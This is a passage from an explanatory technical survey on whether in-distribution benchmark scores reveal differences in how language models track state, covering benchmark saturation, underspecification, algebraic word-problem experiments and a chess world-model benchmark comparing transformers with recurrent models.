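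Errors can also compound less than the simple formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on chains of requests to simulated web services. On single subtasks, 18 of the models scored between 88% and 97%. On chains of 20 subtasks, the average was 74%, excluding groups of chains that no model completed, compared with the 41% expected if failures were independent. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate step. The researchers also suggest that a model that succeeds in the early part of a simulated environment tends to succeed in the later part.

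The longer chains lowered the scores but did not show which model was best, because they came from only eleven environments and all the confidence intervals overlapped. Repeating each task five times separated the models more clearly. They were within 7 points of one another on the share of tasks they completed at least once, but 44 points apart on the share they completed every time. Requiring five successes in a row magnifies small differences, much as lengthening a sequence does.

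The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that independent errors are "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and that no one can yet reliably predict which. The third model in the example above behaves this way, since whether it gets a long sequence right depends almost entirely on how the sequence begins.

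Developers can correct a model's errors from outside the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a 20-disk puzzle of more than a million steps by having several model calls vote on each step. A single model that errs once in 10,000 steps would have about a 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of completing a million steps without an error. Voting corrects occasional slips, but it can't correct a wrong rule that every call applies.

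### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues measured how often benchmarks lose the power to separate the leading models. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the first and fifth scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, and computed the index

S = e^(−R²).

S is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation (S of at least 0.7), including 14 with S of at least 0.9.

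The index depends heavily on how it accounts for test size. The benchmarks ranged from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and to stop the largest from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions, n, with √n. A test with 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100. Suppose the stronger and weaker models from the worked example came first and fifth on the test of 1,000 sequences with 70 updates. The index would be 0.85, which is high saturation. Using n instead of √n would give 0.006, in the lowest of the study's five categories. For sequences with 10,000 updates, the index would be practically zero under both formulas.

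The researchers' own check found the same sensitivity. Using n instead of √n left the benchmarks in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends on a convention, while the ranking of benchmarks depends on it less. The formula also omits closeness to the ceiling, which the researchers' definition of saturation requires, so it gives a high value even when the leading models all have similarly low scores.

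Age and test size had the most consistent association with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the age trend alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as test size increases.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four private ones. Using open-ended rather than multiple-choice questions made no reliable difference, and neither did using templates. English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also older. Citation counts were not significantly associated with saturation once the researchers accounted for age. Benchmarks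 curated by experts, however, seemed less saturated than others of similar age.

Test size is the easiest of these problems to fix for artificial state-tracking tasks, because a program can generate as many new sequences as needed. Ten million sequences of 70 updates would easily separate the weaker model from the stronger one, but they would still come from the same distribution as the training data.

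### Do held-out scores predict scores elsewhere?

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that equal held-out scores can hide large differences between models. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models with similar held-out scores. They trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights. The resulting models had about the same held-out scores but different scores on *stress tests*. Some of these tests compared subgroups of the data, others used data from a changed source, and others altered single examples to see whether the answer changed.

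The researchers distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the training data. In some pictures of skin lesions, for example, the flaw is ink that doctors drew around suspicious spots. A model must use these marks to get the best possible held-out score, so every well-trained copy should have the same weakness. In an underspecified problem, a better solution scores just as well, and whether training finds it depends on chance. The recordings of a performer who never touches the right-hand cup are an extreme case of underspecification, since they fit about 2.2 billion rules equally well.

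A year later, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported a much more regular pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on images, and compared held-out accuracy with accuracy on data from another source. For many pairs of data sets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on a newly collected version, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern networks. One exception was images of breast tissue, where models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

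The lines are straight only after a *probit* transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the corresponding point on a normal distribution. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so 99.3% and 99.93% are as far apart as 50% and 77%. If such a line held for state tracking, the small gap between the weaker and stronger models could predict a large gap on a new source. But the short test measures the gap too roughly for a useful prediction, and a score of 100% can't be placed on the scale because its probit is infinite. A line that fits closely across good and bad models may still misorder the few at the top.

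*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can destroy the correlation between held-out scores and scores on other data, or even reverse it, so that models with better held-out scores do worse elsewhere. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared the losses of more than 6,000 saved versions of language models on different data sets and found regular trends. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct text. The relation between losses on different data sets depended mainly on the training data, and replacing a transformer with Mamba made little difference.

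This is consistent with the theory that different designs can track different kinds of state. The 2025 comparison used general text and questions about common sense and knowledge, which seldom require long chains of dependent updates. Two models could have nearly the same loss on this material even if only one could solve the S₅ word problem at every length. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether the designs have distinct biases or converge on similar solutions when trained on the same data.

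A very large test from the training source would be enough to choose the best model if held-out scores predicted performance elsewhere in state tracking, but more sequences from that source won't help if the problem is underspecified. The image studies give limited grounds for expecting a reliable linear relationship between the two here, because most compared collections of photographs of the same kinds of object, whereas a test of length generalization uses sequences that the training source could never have produced.

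Training several copies of a model with different random seeds would help tell the possibilities apart. If the copies have equal held-out scores but fail at very different lengths, the training data probably did not determine the update rule. If they all fail at about the same length, the cause is more likely something they share, such as a fixed number of layers or a shortcut that models regularly learn from this training.

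## Controlled experiments on algebraic tasks

### Equal scores, different lengths

In an artificial task, the experimenters write the update rule, so they can keep it fixed while changing one thing at a time, such as the training settings, the type of model or the mix of inputs. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues used parity to compare copies of one language model that differed only in their training settings. They took a transformer already trained on ordinary text and trained it further on random strings of 10 to 21 bits, using three learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and two batch sizes (how many examples each step uses). The copies ended with about the same loss on new strings of those lengths, but their accuracies on strings of up to 40 bits differed widely. The regular relationship that Miller and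 colleagues found between held-out scores and scores on other image data did not hold here.

Four models with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters failed on longer strings in much the same way, and the larger ones did no better. The same happened with short Python programs in which each line sets a true-or-false variable, usually from earlier variables, and the model has to give the value on the last line. After training on programs of 3 to 8 lines, the models were nearly perfect on new programs of that length, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer programs of up to 19 lines.

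In one variant, every string had 30 bits, and the training strings contained between 10 and 20 ones. The models scored 100% on new strings in this range but did no better than guessing outside it. They tended to give one answer for strings of mostly ones and the other for strings of mostly zeros. Because parity changes with each additional one, each of these constant answers was correct only for every other count. This is consistent with the parity shortcut that looks up the number of ones in a stored table.

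Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread on a swap-tracking task in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour and trade in pairs, and the model has to say who holds which ball at the end. The researchers trained an ordinary seven-layer transformer and a looped one, which applies a single layer once per swap, on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps. The looped model's computation grows with the length of the problem, though it doesn't carry a hidden state from input to input as a recurrent model does. They also varied whether a swap is written as one symbol or a whole sentence, and whether each input is labelled with its position in the sequence.

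| Model | Form of a swap | Position labels | 2–10 swaps (held-out) | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | one symbol | no | 100% | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Looped | one symbol | yes | 100% | 18.0% | 0% |
| Looped | sentence | yes | 100% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Ordinary | one symbol | no | 100% | 28.1% | 0% |

An answer counts as correct only if all five balls are in the right place. All four models scored 100% on the held-out test with all three random seeds, so the test could not distinguish them, and a larger test set would not have helped. On slightly longer sequences, their accuracies ranged from almost zero to 90%. The input format mattered more than the choice between looped and ordinary layers. A bigger looped model scored 99.4% on 11 to 19 swaps and 35.1% on 20 to 40, while a twelve-layer ordinary transformer scored 38.1% and 0% on the same ranges. Even the best looped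 models were close to chance on 40 to 80 swaps.

### One bit of memory

A test can also expose such differences without longer sequences. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) uses a memory that holds a single bit. "Write 0" stores a 0, "ignore 1" changes nothing, and after "read" the model has to give the stored bit. After "write 0, ignore 1, write 1, ignore 0", the right answer to "read" is 1. The rule is simple, and a two-layer transformer can express it.

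Each training sequence had 256 instructions, of which about 80% were "ignore", 10% "write" and 10% "read". The test sequences differed only in these proportions, with 98% "ignore" instructions in the sparse ones and 10% in the dense ones. Every test sequence could also have occurred in training, but many were extremely unlikely to. For a read late in a training sequence, the chance that the latest write came more than 100 instructions earlier is about 1 in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰). In a sparse sequence, the chance is more than one in three (0.99¹⁰⁰).

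Transformers could appear to have learned the task perfectly when tested on held-out sequences from the training source. But they made scattered errors on both the sparse and the dense sequences, and the error rate varied between random seeds and even during a single training run. An LSTM (long short-term memory network, a nonlinear recurrent model from 1997) made no errors in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training data. Liu and colleagues note that recurrent models might still fail over much longer distances.

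The errors on dense sequences rule out the simplest explanation, that transformers only forget distant writes. The researchers point to two other weaknesses of attention. Its weights can spread too thinly over a long sequence, or they can concentrate on the wrong write. Penalizing spread-out attention cut the error rate about tenfold, but no such change reliably removed the errors in a search over 10,625 trained transformers.

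Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense sequences worked far better than anything else. The same six-layer network then made no detectable errors in 6 of 25 runs, and far fewer than before in the others. A lack of capacity therefore did not cause its original failures. The original training data contained too few of the rare cases, and so did the held-out test.

### Two mechanisms with the same score

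Li and colleagues studied how transformers track rearrangements of three or five objects. They generated a million random sequences of 100 rearrangements, used 90% of them for training, and labeled every step with the correct resulting state. Most of the models were versions of Pythia-160M, an open language model. The trained models used one of two mechanisms.

The *associative* mechanism combines neighbouring updates in rounds, as in the earlier example with eight swaps. Every rearrangement can be built from swaps, and the number needed is either always odd or always even. The *parity-associative* mechanism first tracks this parity, which rules out half of the states. In the cup game, for instance, only three of the six arrangements are possible after four swaps. The model then combines updates in rounds to find the right state among those that remain.

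To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state or its parity from each layer's activations. In parity-associative models, the probes could read the parity several layers before the state, while in associative models they could read it only in the last layer or not at all. The researchers also ran a model on a sequence with an altered first rearrangement and copied in activations from a run on the original sequence to see which ones restored the original answer. The number of early positions that no longer mattered grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if the model works in rounds. Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary for the mechanisms but do not prove them. They found no sign that any model processed the updates one at a time.

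Both types of model were accurate up to about the training length, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. In associative models, accuracy for the state and for its parity fell below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative models, state accuracy fell first, so at some lengths these models could still predict which half of the states contained the correct one. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did.

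The order of the training data alone could determine which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Pythia models usually became associative if they were first trained on ordinary text and parity-associative if they started from random weights. Training a model on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity-associative mechanism. Errors early in training indicated which mechanism a model would learn, because parity-associative models learned the parity at all 100 positions before they learned the states. A held-out score at the end of training does not distinguish the two mechanisms.

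### Tracking a class of states

A model that computes only the parity can rule out half of the states but can do no better than chance among the rest. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found that small transformers often compute only the parity or a similar partial result.

The six arrangements of the cups form two classes, three reached by an even number of swaps and three by an odd number. Every swap changes the class, so a model can track the class without tracking the arrangement. If it then assigns a probability of one third to each of the three arrangements in that class, it is right a third of the time.

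Other groups have other classes, which are defined by *commutators*, combinations of the form xyx⁻¹y⁻¹. These also served as the AND gate in the proof about five objects. Since xy = (xyx⁻¹y⁻¹)yx, a commutator is the difference that the order of two updates makes. Two states belong to the same class if they differ only by commutators, so reordering the inputs can change the final state without changing its class. In group theory, these classes are called *cosets* of the commutator subgroup. If each class has f members, a model that tracks only the class should be right with probability 1/f.

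Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers with about three million parameters on sequences of 100 random group elements, labeled with the correct state at every position. The models got the first few states right, then their accuracy fell to a plateau. One of the groups was A₄, the twelve rearrangements of four objects that take an even number of swaps. These fall into three classes of four, according to how they permute the three ways of splitting the objects into two pairs. Between positions 17 and 100, a model trained on A₄ predicted the right class 99.96% of the time and the right state 24.98% of the time. It assigned 0.05% of its probability to states outside the right class and divided the rest almost evenly among the class's four members.

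The same network scored 99.26% on exact states when counting around a cycle of eight. The order of the inputs doesn't matter in that task, so every class contains a single state. Across the other groups, accuracy within the right class closely followed class size.

| Group | States | Classes | States per class (f) | 1/f | Exact state right, given the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₄ (symmetries of a square) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% |
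| S₃ (three objects) | 6 | 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.32–33.39% |
| A₄ | 12 | 3 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
| SL(2,3) (a group of matrices) | 24 | 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S₄ (four objects) | 24 | 2 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S₅ (five objects) | 120 | 2 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

A₄ and SL(2,3) both have three classes, but accuracy on SL(2,3) was half as high because its classes are twice as large. In A₅ all 60 states belong to one class, so knowing the class doesn't help, and the transformers were right about one time in 60.

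To explain why accuracy settles at this level, Zhang and Li consider a predictor that ignores order and uses only how often each element occurs. They prove that for sequences of three or more inputs, it can compute a property of the final state without error only if all members of a class share that property. The sequences x, y, z and x, z, y, each followed by the same elements that leave the state unchanged, have the same element counts, so the predictor must give both the same answer. But their products differ by a commutator. Since x, y and z can be any elements, the predictor cannot compute without error any property that differs between two members of a class.

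A second theorem concerns how often such a predictor can name the exact state by making the best possible guess. If the inputs are independent and uniformly random, its accuracy C after t updates satisfies

0 ≤ C − 1/f ≤ (1 − 1/f) √((t + 3)/2^(t+1)).

The upper bound shrinks quickly with sequence length. For A₄ it is 25.7% after 17 updates, and after 100 updates it exceeds 25% by less than one part in 10¹⁴. The bound is higher for short sequences because the order of the inputs sometimes makes no difference, for example when they are all the same.

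The trained transformers behaved much like this predictor. In 28 runs on seven groups, shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed the predictions beyond the initial stretch that the model got right. This does not prove that the models ignored order entirely, and not every transformer ended up with these classes. In another set of experiments, with a different network and inputs, 5 of 21 runs produced finer classes that depend on order.

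Longer training did not solve the problem. After five million weight updates, a transformer trained on S₄ was reliable for only the first nine positions. At later positions, it had the right class 99.67% of the time and the right state in 8.28% of those cases, almost exactly one in twelve. Zhang and Li found that the training signals that would teach a model to distinguish states within a class point in different directions for different examples and largely cancel out. They could not establish that this cancellation keeps the models on the plateau.

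Li and colleagues' transformers did learn S₅ exactly at length 100 from the same kind of data. They were much larger than Zhang and Li's networks, and many had been pretrained on text. Depth may also help explain the difference, since combining 100 updates in pairs takes seven rounds and Zhang and Li's networks had only four layers.

The A₄ failure appeared on sequences from the training source. It was visible because the test scored the exact state, whereas scoring only the class would have given 99.96%. Whether a held-out test saturates therefore depends on how it scores answers as well as on where its examples come from. Checking whether a predicted move is legal is lenient in the same way.

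Recurrent models also went through partial solutions, but of a broader kind. In the cup game, someone who follows only the ball can update its position swap by swap, which sorts the six arrangements into three classes of two. The ball's position is not enough to combine updates in rounds, because someone who knows only that a block of swaps takes the ball from left to right can't work out where the block would take a ball that started in the middle. In Zhang and Li's survey, nonlinear recurrent models passed through classes of this type, but standard transformers never settled on them.

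On A₅, for example, six recurrent networks went through a stage of tracking only two of the five objects. That leaves three possible states, and their accuracy was about one third. Zhang and Li took the part of the hidden state that seemed to hold the positions of these two objects and exchanged it between two sequences. Over the next 50 steps, at least 90% of the predictions followed the sequence that the transplanted part came from. All six networks later became almost perfect, though one then lost the ability. With a higher learning rate, three other networks never exceeded 4% accuracy.

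### How much data each model needs

Held-out tests can separate models until they have all mastered the training distribution, which is the main qualification to the case against in-distribution testing. Ebrahimi and colleagues, for example, trained more than 200,000 networks to find the smallest training set each type of model needs to pass a held-out test.

The researchers' main task was addition modulo m, in which the running total wraps around at m. They used values of m from 2 (parity) to 100 and maximum lengths from 5 to 30. For each training-set size, they tried three learning rates with five random seeds for each, and counted the size as sufficient if at least one of the fifteen networks had almost no loss on the held-out data. They then searched for the smallest sufficient size. The models were a six-layer transformer, an LSTM and a linear recurrent model with a full, input-dependent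 matrix, which they call a dense state-space model.

The amount of data depended heavily on what the training examples contained. For the inputs 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and m = 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, and the researchers presented them in three formats:

- *Outcome supervision* gives only the final answer, 0.
- *Chain of thought* has the model read all five inputs and then write out the five totals in order.
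- *Aligned chain of thought* has the model give each total right after the corresponding input. The word-problem experiments of Li and colleagues and of Zhang and Li also work this way.

The table gives the smallest sufficient number of training sequences for parity, with lengths spread evenly from 2 to 20.

| Format | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | not learned | 64 | 38 |
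| Chain of thought | 744 | 13,400 | not learned |
| Aligned chain of thought | about 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

An ordinary held-out test would separate the transformer from the recurrent models after training on 1,000 sequences in the aligned format, but all three can pass after training on a few thousand. The gap in how much training data they need grows with the number of states and with sequence length. For m = 5 and the same lengths, the transformer needed about two million aligned sequences and the LSTM needed 80. When the maximum length for parity rose from 5 to 30, the transformer's requirement rose from 27 sequences to 11,700, while the LSTM's fell from four to two because each longer sequence contains more labelled steps.

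Recurrent models track state better than transformers in two of the formats, but worse in the third, chain of thought. With chain of thought, a transformer can look back at the input and at the totals it has already written, so each new total takes only one more addition. A recurrent model starts writing its totals only after reading the whole input, which it has to store in a fixed-size hidden state. Memory, rather than the update rule, therefore limits its performance.

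Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured how much learning at one length helps at another. They added up the smallest training sets needed by separate models, each trained on a single length, and divided the sum by the smallest set needed by one model for all lengths. A ratio above 1 means that learning at one length helps at others. In addition modulo 5, the LSTM and the dense state-space model had ratios far above 1 with outcome supervision and aligned labels. The transformer's ratio was about 1 or lower in every format. With chain of thought it was 0.28, so one transformer for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as the separate transformers combined. Mamba's ratio was slightly higher than the transformer's in two formats but far below those of the other recurrent models. The pattern was similar for S₅ and for transformers modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia.

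This ratio uses only in-distribution tests, yet it corresponded to length generalization. On sequences twice the maximum training length, the transformers were at or close to chance in every format, while both recurrent models were almost perfect in nearly all settings with aligned labels. The correspondence is useful, but estimating each ratio takes hundreds of training runs, whereas testing on longer sequences takes one trained model. There were also exceptions within a single type of model. An LSTM trained on the final parity of up to 20 inputs was perfect at 40, but one trained on up to 30 inputs was barely above chance at 60.

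### When recurrent models fail

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with chain of thought and an LSTM on tasks based on three groups of 60 elements each, including A₅. Both models succeeded on held-out data for all three tasks. The researchers then divided each group's elements into subsets, drew the inputs for each training sequence from a single subset, and mixed the subsets in the test sequences. All the states could still occur in training. The transformer got the mixed sequences right, and the LSTM did not.

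A transformer that writes out each state needs only the last state it wrote and the next input, and mixing the inputs doesn't change either one. Longer sequences are harder for it because it has to find the next input at an unfamiliar distance. Anil and colleagues observed this when they trained their language models to write out intermediate steps. If the input was longer than those in training, even the early steps were often wrong. So a model can pass one out-of-distribution test and fail another, and the ranking of two models can depend on the test.

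Linear recurrent models have a weakness of their own, which *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* traces to their inability to correct small errors in the hidden state. Suppose a series of inputs leaves every state as it was, such as the same swap made twice. In a linear recurrent model its total effect on the hidden state is h → Ah + b. If the vectors c₁ and c₂ represent two different states, an exact model returns both to themselves:

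Ac₁ + b = c₁ and Ac₂ + b = c₂, so A(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂.

An error that moves the hidden state part of the way from c₁ towards c₂ therefore keeps its full size after the update, and later errors add to it. In the parity solution that multiplies a number by −1, for example, a value that has drifted from 1 to 1.1 stays at 1.1 or −1.1 until another error changes it. A nonlinear update can move the value back towards 1 or −1, whichever is nearer.

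The paper tests this with training sequences of up to 60 updates and test sequences of up to 1,000. The table shows the longest sequence length tested at which two-layer models, with the best settings the researchers found, were still right at least 90% of the time.

| Model | Parity | Counting around a cycle of six | Three objects (S₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | not learned |
| Mamba-3 | 300 | 100 | 60 |
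| Mamba with negative multipliers | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Linear model with input-controlled gates | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Simple nonlinear recurrent model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All but one of these models could pass a test on S₃ at the training length, but their length limits ranged from 60 to at least 1,000. The linear model that reached 1,000 shows that slow drift can be harmless over long sequences. On S₃, the researchers could predict where the linear models would fail, because accuracy broke down around the point where the spread of hidden states representing the same state reached half the distance between those representing different states. Expressive power in exact arithmetic is therefore a poor guide to how long a sequence a model can track accurately.

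### From group elements to code

Most of these experiments give the model a correct label for every state, which ordinary text does not. Siems and colleagues brought the S₅ word problem closer to normal training data by presenting it as records of Python sessions, in which commands rearrange the values of five variables and an occasional print statement reveals part of the result. The model is trained only to predict the next token, so it has to track the variables to predict what a print statement will show.

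They trained three models, each with 280 million parameters, on 15,000 such records of 8 to 64 commands. A DeltaNet whose eigenvalues can be negative learned the task in all five runs and stayed accurate on records with 128 commands and fewer print statements. A DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues and a transformer did not learn to track the variables reliably. In one layer of the successful DeltaNet, the researchers found a single component whose eigenvalues were close to −1. Restricting that component's eigenvalues lowered accuracy, while restricting those of any other component had no effect.

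In a separate experiment, they trained an existing transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on the same kind of record. Its accuracy fell as print statements became rarer, and when each command rearranged all the variables at once, it failed unless a print statement followed every command. The success of Li and colleagues' transformers on S₅ was therefore partly due to the labels they received at every step.

Real programs also contain updates that a reader can't fully observe. If a line swaps a and b only when a random number is below 0.5, the reader can only give each order a probability of one half until a later print statement reveals which is right. Siems and colleagues show that for some sequences of this kind, the natural way for a linear recurrent model to store these probabilities makes the numbers shrink exponentially. Nonlinear models can rescale them at each step. Word problems can't test for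 this difference because their updates are always fully visible.

Uniformly random inputs are another simplification. They make every state about equally common and nearly every update important, and the 1/f plateaus depend on this. Text, code and games repeat some situations constantly and almost never reach others, so an artificial task can't show how often a shortcut would fail in practice, or which shortcut a model would learn from such data. The input format also matters a great deal. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, replacing single symbols with sentences reduced the looped transformer's performance on 11 to 19 swaps from strong to almost nothing, even though each version was run with or without position labels, whichever worked better.

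Most of the models in these experiments are also small, and many started from random weights. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports training runs that largely agree with the theory, with some surprises on very long sequences. Siems and colleagues note that designs that do well on permutation tasks have so far brought only modest gains on real-world tasks. This may be because ordinary language tests seldom require long chains of exact updates, or because something other than the update rule limits the models. Chess also has an exact update rule, but people choose the moves, so some positions come up in thousands of games and most never occur.

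## A benchmark built from ten million chess games

Human chess players are a real counterpart to the made-up performer who almost never moves the right-hand cup, because they seriously consider only a few of the dozens of legal moves in a typical position. Walker and Lyons use Chess-World-Model to test the same trained networks on human games and on games of random legal moves. This comparison provides the most direct evidence so far on whether near-perfect held-out scores hide differences in state tracking.

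### The task

The model receives a game as a list of moves and has to output the full position after each one. Each move gives only the starting and target squares, plus the new piece if a pawn promotes. The notation doesn't include which piece moves, so a move's effect depends on the position. For example, e1g1 is castling if the white king is on e1, and the rook on h1 also moves to f1. If a rook or queen is on e1, only that piece moves. A model that always treated e1g1 as castling would rarely be wrong about human games.

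The position consists of 75 labels.

| Part of the state | Labels | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 64 | empty or one of 12 pieces |
| Side to move | 1 | White or Black |
| Castling rights | 4 | available or not |
| En passant square | 2 | its column and row, or none |
| Halfmove clock | 2 | single moves since the last capture or pawn move, in two bytes |
| Fullmove number | 2 | rises by one after each move by Black, in two bytes |

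The labels leave out earlier positions, which matter only for draws by repetition. Exact-state accuracy counts a state as correct only if all 75 labels are right, which is much stricter than averaging over labels. On full-length random games, the largest transformer gets 99.33% of the labels right but only 72.93% of the states. *Grid-Bench* (2026) lists Chess-World-Model as one of two recent benchmarks that score recovery of the complete state.

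### The games and the models

The training games come from ten million games that people played on the website Lichess in March 2025. Walker and Lyons set aside about 0.5% of them for validation and used 10,000 games from April 2025 as the human test set. For the random test set, a program chose each move uniformly at random from the legal moves until the game ended.

Random players rarely finish a game quickly. Dividing the published totals gives about 329 positions per random game and 70 per human game. A low score on the random games could therefore come from their length alone. A third test set controls for this by cutting random games to the lengths of human games.

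The random test games contain the same 1,968 moves as the training games, if a move is defined by its starting square, target square and promotion. Only the order of the moves and the positions they lead to are new.

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three linear recurrent models: Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues allowed; Mamba-3, a successor to Mamba with a more expressive update; and SLiCE, which updates its hidden state with a block-diagonal matrix of 8 × 8 blocks. Each design had versions with one, two, four and six layers, with roughly 3, 8, 18 and 38 million parameters respectively. They chose the training settings from 1,728 short runs, then trained the chosen configurations from scratch for four passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

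### Results on the three test sets

The table gives exact-state accuracy in percent.

| Test games | Model | 3 million | 8 million | 18 million | 38 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Transformer | 26.82 | 74.44 | 99.86 | 99.96 |
| | SLiCE | 41.20 | 96.57 | 99.85 | 99.95 |
| | Mamba-3 | 51.96 | 98.13 | 99.94 | 99.99 |
| | Gated DeltaNet | 49.47 | 99.12 | 99.93 | 99.96 |
| Random, human lengths | Transformer | 12.38 | 39.10 | 92.51 | 97.38 |
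| | SLiCE | 19.44 | 74.65 | 94.40 | 96.60 |
| | Mamba-3 | 26.47 | 81.62 | 97.52 | 99.03 |
| | Gated DeltaNet | 23.68 | 88.43 | 98.06 | 98.71 |
| Random, full length | Transformer | 2.67 | 8.58 | 59.45 | 72.93 |
| | SLiCE | 4.14 | 33.16 | 70.85 | 73.46 |
| | Mamba-3 | 5.66 | 33.31 | 68.78 | 81.13 |
| | Gated DeltaNet | 5.05 | 36.15 | 56.88 | 61.19 |

The human games separate the designs well at the two smaller sizes. With 8 million parameters, every recurrent model scores above 96% and the transformer scores 74%. At the third size, the four models score within 0.09 percentage points of one another, and at the largest within 0.04. On random games of the same length, the spread is 5.6 points at the third size and 2.4 at the largest, where the 95% confidence intervals of the four models don't overlap.

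Based on the published whole-game accuracies, the largest transformer makes at least one error in 39 of the 10,000 human games, and Mamba-3 does so in 24. If the two models were equally good and failed independently, their 63 failures would split at least this unevenly about 8% of the time. On random games of matched length, the transformer fails in 2,338 games per 10,000 and Mamba-3 in 1,062, a gap that chance can't explain.

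Walker and Lyons conclude that scale can conceal poor state tracking, because larger models may learn shortcuts that work on human games. Their results support this for the human test, which can no longer show the remaining errors. But scale also removed most of the errors. Mamba-3's score on length-matched random games rose from 26% at the smallest size to 99% at the largest. It could not have improved this much by learning patterns specific to human play. The largest models seem to have learned nearly all of the update rule, and they differ in how reliably they apply it to unusual positions.

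At the largest size, 38 million parameters, the transformer overtakes SLiCE, a recurrent model, scoring 97.38% on length-matched random play against 96.60%. The theory about S₅ allows this because it concerns sequences of unlimited length. In a human game of 69 moves, each of the 32 pieces moves about twice on average. A transformer can work out what stands on a square by finding the last move that ended there and tracing that piece back to its starting square, which usually takes only a few steps. This may explain the result, but nobody has checked whether the trained network works this way. Bad luck may also have lowered SLiCE's score. Its best configuration from the short training runs became unstable in the long one, so Walker and Lyons used the second best.

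### Memorized positions do not explain the human scores

Positions recur across chess games, especially in the opening, so a model could get part of its score by recalling positions from training. Walker and Lyons checked for this by comparing the test games with 680 million training states. Of the states in the human test, 17.24% came from an opening sequence that also occurs in training, and 22.52% matched a training state in everything except the two move counters. Only five of the 10,000 games were complete duplicates.

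The scores hardly change without this overlap. The four largest models score between 99.93% and 99.98% on the 542,148 human test states whose position never occurs in training, all of which a stored table of training positions would fail. The results for unseen move sequences are the same.

Random play is therefore hard for some reason other than novelty. By calculation, the largest models err roughly 25 to 50 times as often on length-matched random states as on unseen human states. Unseen human positions still follow patterns common in human play. For example, the king has usually castled behind its pawns, and the piece that just moved is usually one a player would want to move. Walker and Lyons note that their check can't exclude shortcuts based on such patterns. It also doesn't identify any, so what the models rely on is still unknown.

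### What the saturated scores still ranked

Two models that never make a mistake can still differ in loss, since one may give the right labels more probability. Loss on human games ranks the largest models much as random play does.

| Model, 38 million parameters | Validation loss (millionths) | Human test loss (millionths) | Exact state, length-matched random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 0.73 | 12.9 | 99.03% |
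| Gated DeltaNet | 1.8 | 34.3 | 98.71% |
| Transformer | 7.5 | 29.3 | 97.38% |
| SLiCE | 13.2 | 26.7 | 96.60% |

At the largest size, validation loss puts the four models in the same order as length-matched random play. In the published tables, the two orders also match at the two smallest sizes, and at 18 million parameters only the transformer and SLiCE change places. This is stronger evidence than a match at one size, which could easily be luck because four models have only 24 possible orders. Validation accuracy also gives the right order at the largest size when kept to three decimals, from 99.999% for Mamba-3 to 99.971% for SLiCE, so saturation at that size hid the size of the gap more than it hid the order.

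This is weaker support for in-distribution testing than it may appear. Gated DeltaNet ranks last instead of second on test loss, which also comes from human games. The validation set has about 50,000 games and the test set 10,000, and with models this accurate, a handful of games can determine the average. For a variant of Gated DeltaNet with the same number of parameters, resampling the test games gives a 95% interval from 11 to 78 millionths, a range that contains all four test losses in the table.

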